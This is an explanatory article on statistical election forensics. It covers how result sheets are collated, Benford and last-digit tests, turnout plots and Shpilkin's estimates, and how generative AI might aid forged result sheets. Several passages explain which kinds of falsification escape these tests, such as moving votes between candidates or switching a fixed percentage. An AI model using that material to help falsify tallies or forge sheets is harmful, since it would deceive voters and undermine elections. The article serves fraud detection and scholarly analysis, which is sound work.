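# Can statistical election forensics detect AI-assisted falsification of vote tallies and result sheets?

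## How polling station counts become a national result

Election forensics is the statistical analysis of published election results to find patterns that honest voting would be unlikely to produce. It uses tallies, the vote counts that election bodies report for each polling station or for each level at which counts are added together, and needs no access to the ballots. Related work examines images of result sheets, the paper forms on which polling station officials record the count. Both have relied in part on falsifiers' mistakes. People who make up numbers favour some digits over others, and when a few people fill in the forms for many stations, the same handwriting may appear on all of them. Falsifications made with generative models, AI systems that produce text, numbers or images resembling their training data, need not contain these mistakes, and it is an open question how well the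 detection methods would work against them.

Whether forensics can detect falsification depends partly on the route a vote count takes, because each stage lets different people change different things. Most of that route is still on paper. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Warner, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports that 77% of countries compile results at the polling station before sending them on. Hand counting remains the most common method, according to ACE Project's *Results Management Systems*, part of an online reference work for election officials. Nigeria is a good example because the National Assembly's *Electoral Act, 2026* sets out nearly every stage, and Nigerian courts have jailed officials for falsifying results.

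### The count and the result sheet

A hypothetical polling station has 600 registered voters. On election day, officials accredit 420 of them, which means confirming each person's identity and recording the total. In Nigeria, officials confirm identity with a biometric device called BVAS. Three of the 420 leave without voting, so the box holds 417 ballots. Candidate A has 228 votes and candidate B has 174. Officials reject the other 15 ballots because voters marked them incorrectly or left them blank.

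In the general procedure ACE Project describes, the ballot box stays at the polling station when voting closes. Officials empty it in front of party agents and observers, check each ballot, sort the valid ones into piles by candidate, and count them. Agents may inspect ballots and object, and in Nigeria they may demand one recount. The presiding officer then enters the votes on the result sheet (Form EC8A in Nigeria, Form 34A in Kenya), signs and stamps it, has the agents countersign it, and announces the result.

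Ballot stuffing, the adding of ballots that no eligible voter cast, has to happen before the count. The accreditation total limits how many ballots can be added, because the Act obliges the presiding officer to cancel the result of any station with more votes than accredited voters. In the invented station, that leaves room for three extra ballots. Anyone who wants to add 60 must also inflate the accreditation record, and the obvious names to use are those of the 180 registered voters who stayed at home. Mebane (2006), in *Election Forensics*, quotes a 1934 account by Joseph Harris of people who stuffed the box and wrote into the poll books the names of voters who had not turned up, had died or had moved away. PLAC's *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet from a Nigerian policy centre, treats compromised accreditation data as a weakness in every later stage.

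Rewriting the sheet is less work. The presiding officer moves 60 votes from B to A, so the sheet reads 288 to 114. The total is still 402 valid votes, or 417 with the 15 rejected ballots, which is still below 420. The sheet therefore passes every arithmetic check. The change also widens A's lead by 120 votes, twice as much as stuffing 60 ballots would.

| | Honest count | 60 votes moved from B to A | 60 ballots stuffed for A |
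|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Accredited | 420 | 420 | 480 (also false) |
| Ballots | 417 | 417 | 477 |
| Votes for A | 228 | 288 | 288 |
| Votes for B | 174 | 114 | 174 |
| Rejected | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Turnout | 69.5% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| A's share of valid votes | 56.7% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

In the lecture slides *Election Forensics*, which share their title with the earlier paper, Mebane (2024) calls the moved votes "stolen" and the added ones "manufactured". Manufactured votes raise both turnout and A's share, while stolen votes leave turnout unchanged, so a turnout check misses them. A recount would expose a rewritten sheet, because the ballots still show 228 and 174. As Mebane pointed out in 2006, a recount would not expose stuffed ballots, because they would be counted again with the rest.

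The main obstacle for a dishonest presiding officer is that other people hold copies of the result. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Good Commonwealth Electoral Practice* says that party agents should sign the result they witnessed or give written reasons for refusing, and that they should receive a signed copy. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, says officials should immediately post one copy on the notice-board, keep another at the station, send a third to a higher level, and give further copies to the agents and observers present. The Carter Center includes this passage in its collection of election standards. If several people who distrust one another hold copies showing 228 and 174 votes, they can use them to challenge a later figure of 288. Warner and colleagues note that the allegations in the court case that overturned Malawi's 2019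 presidential election included forged signatures that differed from those on the forms monitors had collected at the polling centres.

This safeguard depends on parties having agents at the polling station. Under the Nigerian Act, agents countersign only "where available", and a party too poor or too weak to staff a station has no copy of the results from it.

### Transmission and collation

The presiding officer takes the paper form to a collation centre, under guard and with any agents who are present, and now also sends the result to a results portal, a public website where the election body posts images of result sheets. In Nigeria, the accreditation device also scans the sheet, according to the technology handbook of the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC). Coverage is high, though never quite complete. After council elections in the capital territory and several by-elections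 on 21 February 2026, INEC (2026) counted over 93% of polling unit results on the portal by 2 p.m. the next day. If the network fails, the paper form remains the legal basis for collation, and PLAC warns that the electronic and manual records may then disagree. The civil society groups of EU-SDGN have questioned a new electronic version of the form and a validation step that takes place out of public view before publication.

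Collation adds up the tallies from polling stations. Nigeria does this by ward, local government area and state, and then nationally for the presidency. Before announcing a total, the collation officer must confirm that its votes and accreditation figures match those sent directly from the polling units. In a dispute, the officer checks the original sheets, the accreditation devices and the transmitted data. The law therefore relies mainly on the collation officer to catch falsified totals, even though that officer is well placed to falsify them.

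Peter Ogban, a professor of soil science, was the returning officer for a Senate seat in Akwa Ibom State in 2019. INEC accused him of moving 5,000 votes from a leading candidate to a losing one "without altering the overall total valid votes cast to avoid detection" (People and Power, *Court jails UNICAL professor for election results manipulation*, 2021). This is the same method as in the invented station, on a larger scale. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in April 2025 (Peoples Gazette, *Appeal Court upholds three-year jail term for professor over electoral fraud*, 2025). In February 2025, another court jailed a second professor for publishing fabricated results in a state constituency (Sahara Reporters, 2025).

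Shifting 5,000 votes at 60 votes a station would take 84 presiding officers, but one man did it at the collation table. The penalties in the Act partly reflect this difference. An officer who intentionally collates or announces a false result faces at least ten years in prison, while a presiding officer who wilfully breaks the rules on counting and transmission faces a fine or at least six months in prison.

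But altered collation is also the easiest falsification to expose if the station sheets are public, because anyone can add them up and compare the sum with the announced total, without statistical analysis. ACE Project advises that observers, party agents and journalists should always be able to trace a single station's result through the tabulation. The linked records that allow this, from the national result back to the ballots counted at polling stations, form a verification chain. Where the chain is complete, an official who wants to cheat must falsify many sheets instead of changing one total. Producing plausible numbers and documents in bulk would help with that.

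### Insiders and outsiders

An insider controls official records, while an outsider can only spread images. Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, a report for the Venice Commission, attribute most manipulation to public authorities and add that a ruling party can in principle do much greater damage than any single presiding officer. Their other suspects include opposition groups, hackers and foreign governments. The distinction depends on control over the record rather than job title. A hacker who gets into the collation system is for practical purposes an insider, while a party agent who sat through the whole count and has a genuine copy of the result sheet is still an outsider, because the agent cannot change the record.

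Outsiders can use false sheets to discredit a true result. After Kenya's 2022 presidential election, the losing candidate's lawyers filed affidavits with Forms 34A attached, which party agents had supposedly supplied. Nation's *Judges* reproduces the Supreme Court's finding that these forms differed significantly from the originals, the certified copies and the images on the public portal. Switch TV reported from the same judgment that the forms on the portal, at the national tallying centre and held by candidates' agents all matched.

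A mismatch between two images does not show who falsified what. If the portal has 288 and 114 for the invented station while a photograph on social media has 228 and 174, either an official rewrote the sheet or somebody forged the photograph. Investigators need further copies or the ballots to tell which happened. The Malawian allegations contrasted the monitors' copies with the official forms, whereas in Kenya in 2022 the agents' copies supported the official forms.

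None of these cases required a generative model. A model probably helps insiders least with inventing the numbers. Bochsler and colleagues wrote in 2018 that some fraudsters know which features of the figures analysts will inspect and have tools to generate figures that pass. A model extends that ability to people without statistical training.

AI makes a bigger difference to the forging of documents. When Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017, the defects it listed included altered forms, signatures that appeared made up, forms in the same handwriting and one person named as presiding officer at different stations. Warner and colleagues, who quote the list, note that irregular forms can have innocent causes. For example, an official whose forms never arrived may write the result on loose paper. Still, a small group of forgers would leave the same handwriting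 on many forms, and an image generator can give each sheet different handwriting. Combined with ordinary software, it can also make each sheet agree with its accreditation total and each ward total agree with its sheets. It cannot change the ballots in the box or the copies that agents took home. And since a Nigerian collation officer has to consult the original sheet in a dispute, someone must still forge a paper sheet.

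AI mainly helps an outsider forge more result sheets faster. The forged sheets need to be consistent with one another only if they are meant to add up to a rival national total. A single forgery has to persuade people only until someone compares it with the official sheet, which the public cannot do for stations still missing from the portal.

### Null models, false positives and power

Analysts who have neither copies nor ballots must work from the published numbers. A statistical test compares those numbers with a null model, the statistical description of an honest election. In an example from Bochsler and colleagues, a polling centre has three stations. A wins two of them with 60.1% and 58.7%, and B wins the third with 55%. If the null model assumes that officials spread voters evenly over the three stations, the third result looks suspicious. But if officials divided voters alphabetically,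 a few families who favour B may have ended up at the same station. The suspicious result would then be a false positive, a test result that indicates fraud where there was none.

Analysts usually fix a tolerable rate of false positives in advance, often 5%. They then compute a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as unusual as the actual data if the null model holds. The test signals fraud when the p-value falls below the chosen rate. The true rate of false positives can be much higher. Twenty independent tests at 5% each will raise at least one alarm in about 64% of honest elections. A more basic problem is that the 5% rate depends on an accurate null model, and there is, as Bochsler and colleagues put it, no reliable "physics" of elections from which to derive one. The actual rate can be measured only on elections known to be honest.

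Power is the probability that a test signals fraud when fraud of a given size took place. It generally grows with the size of the fraud and the number of stations, and it depends heavily on the kind of fraud. A test that uses only turnout can detect the 60 moved votes in the invented station no better than chance, because moving votes leaves turnout at 69.5%. Stuffing 60 ballots at each of many such stations would raise turnout, which the test could detect.

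Analysts reasoned this way before the field had a name. Alexander Sobyanin used official returns to argue that fraud in the vote count of Russia's 1993 constitutional referendum involved more than nine million false ballots, without which turnout would have missed the required 50%. Myagkov, Ordeshook and Shakin (2010), in *Introduction*, trace their book on election fraud to his attempt. Myagkov and Ordeshook, in *Russian Elections*, read aberrant turnout distributions as evidence that ballot stuffing and inflated counts had spread from Russia's ethnic republics to its other regions by 2007. Digit analysis developed over the same period, and analysts applied it to Venezuela's disputed 2004 recall referendum.

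Mebane coined the term "election forensics" in 2006, according to *Election Fraud* (Medzihorsky 2015). He wanted a test that needed no theory of the politics involved and that officials could run routinely to choose precincts for closer inspection. He also conceded that recorded votes alone can never prove fraudulent intent. *A Guide to Election Forensics* (Hicken and Mebane 2017) tells users of an online toolkit funded by the American aid agency USAID that the methods find anomalies and that proof of fraud has to come from other evidence.

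By 2024 Mebane was using the term more widely, to include comparisons of reported results with independent counts and with risk-limiting audits. For the independent counts, observers collect results from a random sample of stations. In the audits, officials check randomly drawn paper ballots by hand until the chance of confirming a wrong winner is below a set limit. Both comparisons need evidence that the published numbers do not contain, and such evidence is scarce. Podlazov and Makarov (2024), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, observe that other evidence can rarely confirm the extent of the fraud behind a statistical anomaly. They give the municipal elections in one Russian town, Vlasikha, as an exception.

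## Tests on the digits of vote counts

A digit test checks whether the digits of vote counts occur as often as the null model predicts. It needs less information than any other kind of election forensics, because it can be run on a list of tallies without turnout figures, earlier results or a census. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, point out that observers may have only the tallies in countries where fraud is particularly likely. The hard part is knowing how often each digit should occur in an honest election, which depends on the digit's position in the count.

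### First digits

In 1881 Simon Newcomb noticed that the pages of logarithm tables for numbers beginning with 1, 2 or 3 were more worn than the rest. Frank Benford later found the same surplus of low first digits in river areas, populations and X-ray voltages. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

P(first digit = d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. Population growth helps explain this pattern, because a town of 100 people has to double before its population begins with 2, while a town of 800 needs to grow by only an eighth to reach 900. Numbers that span several powers of ten therefore begin with low digits more often.

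Polling station counts have no such spread, because most stations serve similar numbers of voters. In the invented station with 600 registered voters, candidate A had 228 votes. If A gets between 150 and 290 votes at nearly every station of that size, nearly every count begins with 1 or 2, and a first-digit test would signal fraud even in an honest election. *A Novel Benford-Based Approach for Detecting Statistical Anomalies in Precinct-Level Election Data*, by Eigen, Miller and Dayaratna, rejects first-digit tests for this reason, as Mebane had in 2006. People who alleged fraud in the 2020 US presidential election still used first-digit tests.

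### Second digits

Benford's law also covers longer strings of leading digits. A number begins with 18, for example, with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/18). To find how often the second digit is 8, one adds the probabilities of 18, 28, 38 and so on up to 98. In general:

P(second digit = d) = the sum, for k from 1 to 9, of log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d))

For a second digit of 0, the sum runs over 10, 20, ..., 90 and equals 0.0414 + 0.0212 + ... + 0.0048 = 0.1197.

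| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

Weighting each digit by its probability gives a mean of 4.187, compared with 4.5 if all ten digits were equally common. Because the difference is small, an analyst needs a little over 300 counts before a mean of 4.5 falls outside the range that chance would produce around 4.187.

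Mebane's case for testing these frequencies started with voters just before their votes are recorded. Most have a firm intention by then, and a few make mistakes or encounter faulty equipment. In his simulations, a low rate of error combined with support that varied between precincts produced second digits close to the frequencies Benford's law predicts, even when every precinct had the same number of voters. This showed that vote counts can follow the law, but not that they usually do, and Mebane acknowledged that nobody had yet shown the test to suit a wide variety of elections. He also found it unsuitable for counts from individual voting machines when officials divide voters roughly equally among them.

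The test uses the chi-square statistic. For each digit, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number, then adds up the ten results. In an honest election that fits the null model, the total exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. Mebane found that in a race that would otherwise be tied, adding two or three percent to a candidate's counts where that candidate was already strong could push the total above 16.9. Extra votes would have the same effect whether they came from stuffed ballots or a rewritten sheet, so the test might catch stuffing that a recount would miss. Adding votes in a moderate number of randomly chosen precincts did not push the total above the threshold.

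The test gave discouraging results on Florida's 2000 presidential vote. Mebane computed 124 statistics, for two candidates in 62 counties, and raised the threshold to 30.2 to allow for the number of tests, but none reached it. The highest, 28.7, came from Charlotte County, which was not among the counties at the centre of the controversy. Palm Beach County, where a confusing ballot layout had misdirected votes, scored 11.3 for Gore and 16.8 for Bush. The test therefore missed a large distortion of the vote, although the trouble in Florida was mostly spoiled and misdirected votes rather than fraud.

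### The dispute over second digits

Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, concluded from simulations and real elections that the law detected fraud no better than a coin toss. The theoretical objection behind their result is that ordinary politics also affects second digits. If candidate A's support is so steady that most stations report between 200 and 249 votes for A, most second digits will lie between 0 and 4. If a third candidate's supporters switch to B to stop A, and B receives 204 votes at a station instead of 174, the second digit changes from 7 to 0 although every voter acted freely. District boundaries also affect the digits because they determine how each party's voters are spread. Mebane (2007), in *Statistics for Digits*, had himself traced several of the largest American test results to the particular mix of candidate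 support and precinct sizes in a county.

In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane (2011) conceded that a second-digit mean that differs from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. He held that Benford's law, strictly speaking, does not apply to vote counts, and preferred to call the second-digit pattern "Benford-like". He gave the example of Los Angeles, where the presidential votes of 2000 and 2004 persistently departed from the expected digits, though no reasonable person suspected massive fraud. But he objected to how his critics had argued. Their simulated votes came from normal distributions, whose second digits do not generally follow the law, and their Ukrainian data were totals for whole counties, whereas he used precincts.

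Mebane then proposed a different null model, in which the expected second digits depend on the political setting, including how strategically people vote. Only a departure from those adjusted expectations would point to fraud. In *Second-digit Tests for Voters' Election Strategies and Election Fraud* (2012), he simulated strategic, gerrymandered and coerced votes. Each left a different pattern in the second digits, and coercion could be distinguished from the other two. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced by Election Updates, claimed only that the tests can "sometimes" distinguish coercion from strategic voting and gerrymanders.

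This defense of the second-digit test gives up the independence from political theory that Mebane wanted in 2006. An analyst must first know how voters behaved, which is usually one of the things in dispute when an election is contested. Second digits may add some support to a case built on other evidence, but they prove very little on their own.

### Last digits and the habits of people who invent them

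Beber and Scacco avoided most of this trouble by testing the last digit instead. Suppose that A's counts are most common around 230 and rare around 150 and 310. Between 180 and 189, higher counts are more common, so slightly more stations report 189 than 180, and nines outnumber zeros as last digits. Between 270 and 279, higher counts are less common, so zeros outnumber nines. Over the whole range these small surpluses cancel out, and each last digit appears about 10% of the time. Beber and Scacco proved that this holds for any distribution that is close to a straight line over each stretch of ten votes and tapers off at both ends. Their proof does not assume Benford's law or any particular theory of how people vote.

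The last-digit test is reliable only if the counts meet three conditions. They must not cluster too tightly, which as a rule of thumb means a standard deviation of at least 10. They must not pile up against a fixed ceiling, as they would if every station had exactly the same number of voters and nearly all of them chose one party. And few of them can be small, because a minor candidate who gets between one and eight votes at most stations will have hardly any counts ending in 9 or 0. In a two-digit count such as 47, the 7 is also both the second digit and the last, and the second-digit and last-digit tests compare it with different expected frequencies. *Using Vote Counts' Digits to Diagnose Strategies and Frauds* (Mebane 2013) therefore relied on counts above 99 for its last-digit tests on Russian elections.

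A person who invents a count cares about the leading digits, because they decide the election. The last digit can change a count by nine votes at most, so there is no reason to do anything with it except make it look random. People are bad at this. Beber and Scacco review several experiments in which volunteers tried:

- Chapanis (1953) had 13 people write at least 2,520 digits each. All of them avoided repetition, and all had favourite digits, though not the same ones.
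- Rath (1966) found that 20 students favoured 1, 2 and 3, and wrote neighbouring pairs such as 23 too often and distant pairs such as 38 too rarely.
- Boland and Hutchinson (2000) asked 458 students for 25 digits each. About 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which a random sequence would manage only 8% of the time.

People probably avoid repeats because they expect even a short sequence to look like a fair sample of all ten digits, so a second 4 straight after the first seems wrong. In other experiments, paying people to randomise well did not remove the biases, and a study of 46 students, scientists and administrators found no link between education and skill at the task.

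Three cases from the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in health research, are closer to real cheating. The suspect data had unevenly distributed last digits, comparable data from the same studies did not, and the researchers admitted wrongdoing. Medzihorsky, in *Election Fraud*, doubts how far such findings apply to people who falsify elections under different pressures, and adds that they could roll dice to choose their numbers. A random-number generator would not produce these human digit patterns either, and a language model may produce different ones.

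### A worked example

Suppose officials invented the tallies of all 1,000 stations in a region and favoured low digits, as Rath's students did, while avoiding 0 and 9. Under the null model, each last digit would appear 100 times on average.

| Last digit | Expected | Observed | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 115 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 4.00 |
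| 3 | 100 | 125 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 100 | 105 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 100 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 100 | 105 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 100 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 100 | 80 | 4.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27.50 |

The statistic of 27.5 is well above 16.9. An honest election would produce one this large about 0.1% of the time.

If the same officials invent only half the tallies, each digit's expected surplus or shortfall is half as large. The test squares these deviations, so the signal falls to a quarter, or about 6.9, which is less than the 9 or so that chance contributes on average in any election. The power figures below assume that the officials would keep choosing digits at the frequencies in the table.

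| Share of the 1,000 stations falsified | Power |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% |

When a tenth of the stations are falsified, the test detects the fraud barely more often than its 5% false positive rate. Bringing its power back to 98% would take 100,000 stations, roughly as many as Russia has. The example also makes detection easier by assuming that every official prefers the same digits. Chapanis's volunteers preferred different ones, and if officials do too, their habits will partly cancel out when an analyst pools their sheets.

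Partial falsification is surely the normal case. Democratic Audit's *Detecting election fraud* (2019), a summary of research on digit tests, calls it implausible to treat all return sheets as manipulated. Medzihorsky therefore estimated the smallest share of digits that would have to be false, instead of testing whether the digits fit the null model. One of his measures is the share of digits that would have to be changed to make all ten equally common, which is 7% in the example. Another is the share that would have to be removed, which is 30%. Both are minimum figures, and here they are far below the true share, which is 100% because officials invented every number. In an honest election with 1,000 stations, chance alone would typically give about 4% and 15%.

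### Sweden, Nigeria and Senegal

Beber and Scacco first ran their test on Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which nobody suspected of fraud. Across 5,976 wards, each last digit appeared close to 10% of the time in the counts of party votes, total votes and registered voters. When they tested municipalities separately, about 5% had p-values below 0.05, as expected by chance.

The data for Nigeria's 2003 presidential election came from handwritten sheets for all 204 wards of Plateau State, with an average of about 13 polling stations per ward. Most sheets had apparently been filled in by one official, which suits a test of personal habits. The p-value was about 0.01 for the ruling party's votes and below 0.0001 for each of the main opposition party's votes, the registered voters and the total votes. Almost three times as many individual wards failed the test as expected by chance, even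 though the test has little power in a ward with 13 stations.

The surplus consisted mostly of zeros. Without the counts ending in 0, the p-value rises to about 0.11, which is not significant. Tired officials may have innocently rounded their figures. Beber and Scacco replied that a rounded total would often not match the sum of the party votes, yet the wards with many addition errors were generally not the ones with suspicious digits. They suggested instead that officials chose a round total first and then made up party votes to fit it.

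This is plausible, but Nigerian officials overused zero, which volunteers in the laboratory tended to avoid. The laboratory work also predicted a shortage of repeated digits, but the sheets had, if anything, too many. The expected surplus of neighbouring pairs was weak, though distant pairs were suspiciously rare in 20 wards, as predicted. The Plateau figures therefore clearly depart from the null model, but they only partly fit the psychology that is supposed to link such a departure to fraud.

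Beber and Scacco also tested last digits from two presidential elections in Senegal, that of 2000, which had a good reputation, and that of 2007, which was contested. They tested the votes for Abdoulaye Wade, who won both times, and the other usable columns as a second group. The two p-values were 0.45 and 0.80 in 2000, and 0.001 and 0.002 in 2007, when zero was again the most common last digit. If the zeros came from a general habit of rounding among West African officials, they should have appeared in both years. The comparison cannot rule out a change in how officials filled in their forms. The evidence against the 2007 election was also weaker than in Nigeria, and regional observers had called it "sufficiently free and transparent".

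In his 2013 paper, Mebane tested precinct counts from Russian elections in which he considered the evidence of fraud ample. Taken literally, the last-digit results pointed to fraud for Medvedev in 2008, but not for Putin in 2004 and 2012 or for Putin's party in 2011. Mebane found this impossible to believe. Either the test missed the fraud or someone made up the numbers with digit tests in mind, and the digits are not enough to tell which.

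Analysts can also easily run many digit tests, which makes false positives more likely. The Venice Commission report by Bochsler and colleagues lists half a dozen ways to test last digits alone, including their mean and the frequency of zeros and fives, and an analyst can choose among them after looking at the data.

### Newer variants

One recent approach rewrites vote counts in base 3, where a number can begin only with 1 or 2. Under Benford's law, 63.1% of the counts should begin with 1 and 36.9% with 2. The counts span more powers of 3 than of 10, which reduces the problem with first digits, but the result is hard for most people to interpret.

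Eigen and colleagues published a test called L2-BL10 in *Statistical Modelling* in May 2026. It measures how often the last two digits of a vote count match, as in 233 or 400. Under Benford's law, the second and third digits match 10.03% of the time, and the rate gets closer to 10% for later pairs of digits. Beber and Scacco had already looked at repeated digits, but the newer test adds a safeguard. For each county and candidate, the analyst fits a flexible curve to the precinct counts, checks that it fits well, and checks that the last two digits of numbers drawn from it match about 10% of the time. A departure from 10% in the real counts is flagged only if both checks pass.

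In nine American states, the test flagged 33 of 1,356 combinations of county and candidate in 2016, and 17 of 1,326 in 2020. Eigen and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to look further. Some of the flags may well result from the standard chi-square approximation, which can understate p-values in counties with few precincts. In a county with ten precincts, for example, the null model expects one matching pair. Four matching pairs would give a p-value of 0.0016 by the approximation, but the exact probability of four or more is 0.013, about eight times as high. Nebraska, which has many thinly populated counties, accounted for 13 of the 33 flags in 2016. Nobody yet knows how many of the 50 flags across both years are false positives.

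### Falsification that leaves the digits alone

Last-digit tests can detect only numbers that a person made up entirely. When someone stuffs a ballot box and officials then count the ballots honestly, the total comes from a real count, so its last digit is as random as any other. The same is true of votes cast under threat or for money.

Rewriting a sheet may not change the last digits either. Moving 60 votes in the invented station changed 228 to 288 and 174 to 114, so both totals kept their last digits. Peter Ogban's transfer of 5,000 votes in Nigeria would leave the last three digits of both totals unchanged.

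Second-digit tests also have trouble with regular changes. The Heritage Foundation (2024), an American conservative think tank, notes that a Benford's law test would almost surely miss a switch of a fixed percentage of votes between two candidates, and probably also a fixed number of ballots added in every precinct. The test would miss the switch because multiplying every number in a Benford set by the same factor gives another Benford set. Adding a constant can shift second digits, but it leaves evenly spread last digits evenly spread. If every count rises by 7, for example, a last digit of 0 becomes 7 and a 1 becomes 8, and all ten digits remain equally common.

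In the Nigerian data, about one in seven wards in Plateau State reported turnout above 95%, which is hard to believe even with a faulty voter register. These were generally not the wards with suspicious digits.

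## Tests on turnout and vote share

Ballot stuffing changes how many people appear to have voted and for whom, even when it leaves the pattern of last digits unchanged. Tests on turnout and vote share examine how turnout and a party's share vary across polling stations, and how the two are correlated. These tests require the number of registered voters at each station as well as the vote counts.

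### The effect of 100 added ballots

If officials add 100 ballots for A at the hypothetical station, the number of ballots rises from 417 to 517. A now has 328 votes and B still has 174. Turnout rises from 69.5% to 86.2%, and A's share of the valid votes rises from 56.7% to 65.3%. The table shows the station's results as officials add more ballots, until the total reaches 600, the number of registered voters.

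| Ballots added for A | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 69.5% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| A's share of valid votes | 56.7% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| A's votes as a share of registered voters | 38.0% | 46.3% | 54.7% | 63.0% | 68.5% |

Each added ballot counts as one more voter and one more vote for A, so turnout and A's share of registered voters rise by the same number of points. Stuffing alone can raise A's share to at most 70.3%, because B still has 174 votes even at 100% turnout. If a station where B has real support reports 96% for A, someone must also have taken votes away from B.

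Now suppose nobody cheats, but A's party sends minibuses to bring in 100 supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. The result sheet again shows 328 votes for A, 174 for B and 15 rejected ballots. No test that uses only these numbers can distinguish the extra turnout from the stuffing. Analysts therefore have to compare the station with others and make an assumption about how much turnout and support vary in an honest election. Most of the disagreement about these methods concerns that assumption.

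### Plots of polling stations

Analysts usually plot each station as a point, with turnout on one axis and the leading party's share on the other. If turnout and share are not unusually related, most points form a round or elliptical cloud, as *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) explains. Ballot stuffing raises both at some stations, by different amounts, so the cloud grows a tail towards the corner where both are 100%.

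*It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) includes such plots, called fingerprints, for 11 countries. In Russia and Uganda, the main cluster had a long tail, and a second cluster appeared near 100% turnout and 100% of votes for the winner. In the other countries, most polling stations clustered around one level of turnout and support for the winner.

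The plots for two of the other countries had unusual shapes for reasons other than fraud. Canada's had two clusters because the winning Conservatives took 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and more than 40% in eight of the other twelve provinces. Turnout was similar in both clusters, so the plot did not slope as it does after ballot stuffing. Finland's points spread in two directions, which Klimek and colleagues attribute to the True Finns, a party whose radical campaign mobilised voters across the country except around Helsinki.

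Regional differences can look more like stuffing when they affect both turnout and vote share. If villages have 80% turnout and A wins 70% of their votes, while cities have 55% turnout and A wins 40%, the national plot slopes upwards although nobody cheated. Postal voting can also create a separate cluster. Suppose officials report postal ballots as a unit of their own, and 180 of the 200 people who asked for one send it back. The unit has a turnout of 90%, and if it is mainly A's supporters who vote by post, it appears on the plot where a stuffed station would.

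### Shpilkin's estimate of added votes

Sergey Shpilkin, a Russian analyst, developed a way to turn the tail into a number of votes. It starts with two curves. One gives the leading party's votes at stations with each level of turnout, and the other gives the votes of all other parties together. At low turnout the curves usually have the same shape, with the leader's votes a fixed multiple, k, of the others'. The analyst assumes that k would have stayed the same at high turnout if the election had been honest, and counts whatever exceeds it:

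anomalous votes = the sum, over all higher levels of turnout, of (leader's votes − k × other parties' votes)

If honest stations resemble the invented one, k is 228 ÷ 174, or 1.31. After the stuffing, B still has 174 votes, so A should have 1.31 × 174 = 228. A has 328, so the method correctly finds 100 anomalous votes. It overestimates the fraud if officials also move votes from B to A, because the expected vote for A is calculated from B's reduced count. If they move 60 votes, the sheet shows 388 to 114, and the expected vote for A drops to 149. The method then finds 239 anomalous votes when only 160 are false.

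In *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2012) applied the method to Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 and its presidential election of March 2012. They treated the urban and rural parts of each region separately, and generally took k from the lowest-turnout stations that together held a fifth of the ballots. They estimated that about 11 million of the 32.4 million votes for United Russia, the governing party, were anomalous, as were about 7 million of Putin's 45.6 million. Without those votes, United Russia would have had about 39% instead of 49%, and Putin about 60% instead of 64%. They said the United Russia estimate was probably an upper one, because support for a party can rise with turnout for natural reasons.

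The mathematician Neretin (2012), in *On statistical researches of parliament elections in the Russian Federation, 04.12.2011*, rejected the estimate altogether. He accepted that statistics could prove falsification of about 1% or slightly more, but considered stronger claims unsound. He showed plots from Britain, Germany and Israel in which turnout and party support were also related. He argued that Russia is too uneven for anyone to expect tidy curves, and that small stations in hospitals, barracks and ships easily produce high turnout. Mobilisation might also explain the slope. Opponents of the government may vote anyway, while people who see it as the lesser evil may vote only in some places, which raises its share there.

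Neretin doubted that all the official results were genuine. He remarked that nobody seemed to believe the figures from a group of ethnic republics which, together with Mordovia, had supplied 7.3 million of United Russia's votes. He objected that this disbelief came from knowledge of local politics, not from mathematics.

Neretin's calculation for Moscow uses the rule that stuffing raises turnout and the party's share of registered voters by the same number of points. The Moscow plot had two dense areas. In one, turnout was about 50% and United Russia had 25% of the vote, or 12.5% of registered voters. In the other, turnout was 65% and the party had 50% of the vote, or 32.5% of registered voters. The party's share of registered voters was 20 points higher in the second area but turnout was only 15 points higher, so stuffing alone could not explain the difference. Officials would also have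 had to move votes or make up results, which Neretin thought would have required 15,000 to 20,000 silent accomplices. He preferred the explanation that the dense areas were different kinds of neighbourhood.

The presidential election three months later makes that hard to accept. After mass protests, large numbers of volunteer observers went to Moscow's polling stations, and officials streamed video from most of the country's stations online. Moscow's results now formed one dense area instead of two, and Putin's share was now lower where turnout was higher. The city's neighbourhoods were the same as before, although the candidates and the public mood had changed.

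Kobak and colleagues also answer the objection about regional mixing well. United Russia's share rose significantly with turnout among stations in the same constituency in nearly half of Russia's constituencies, and fell significantly in only about 3%. When they separated large rural stations from small ones, their estimate dropped only from 11 million to 10.5 million. In constituencies where only some stations used electronic scanners to count ballots, United Russia did on average 7.1 percentage points worse at those stations, although officials may have put more scanners in city centres, where the party was weaker.

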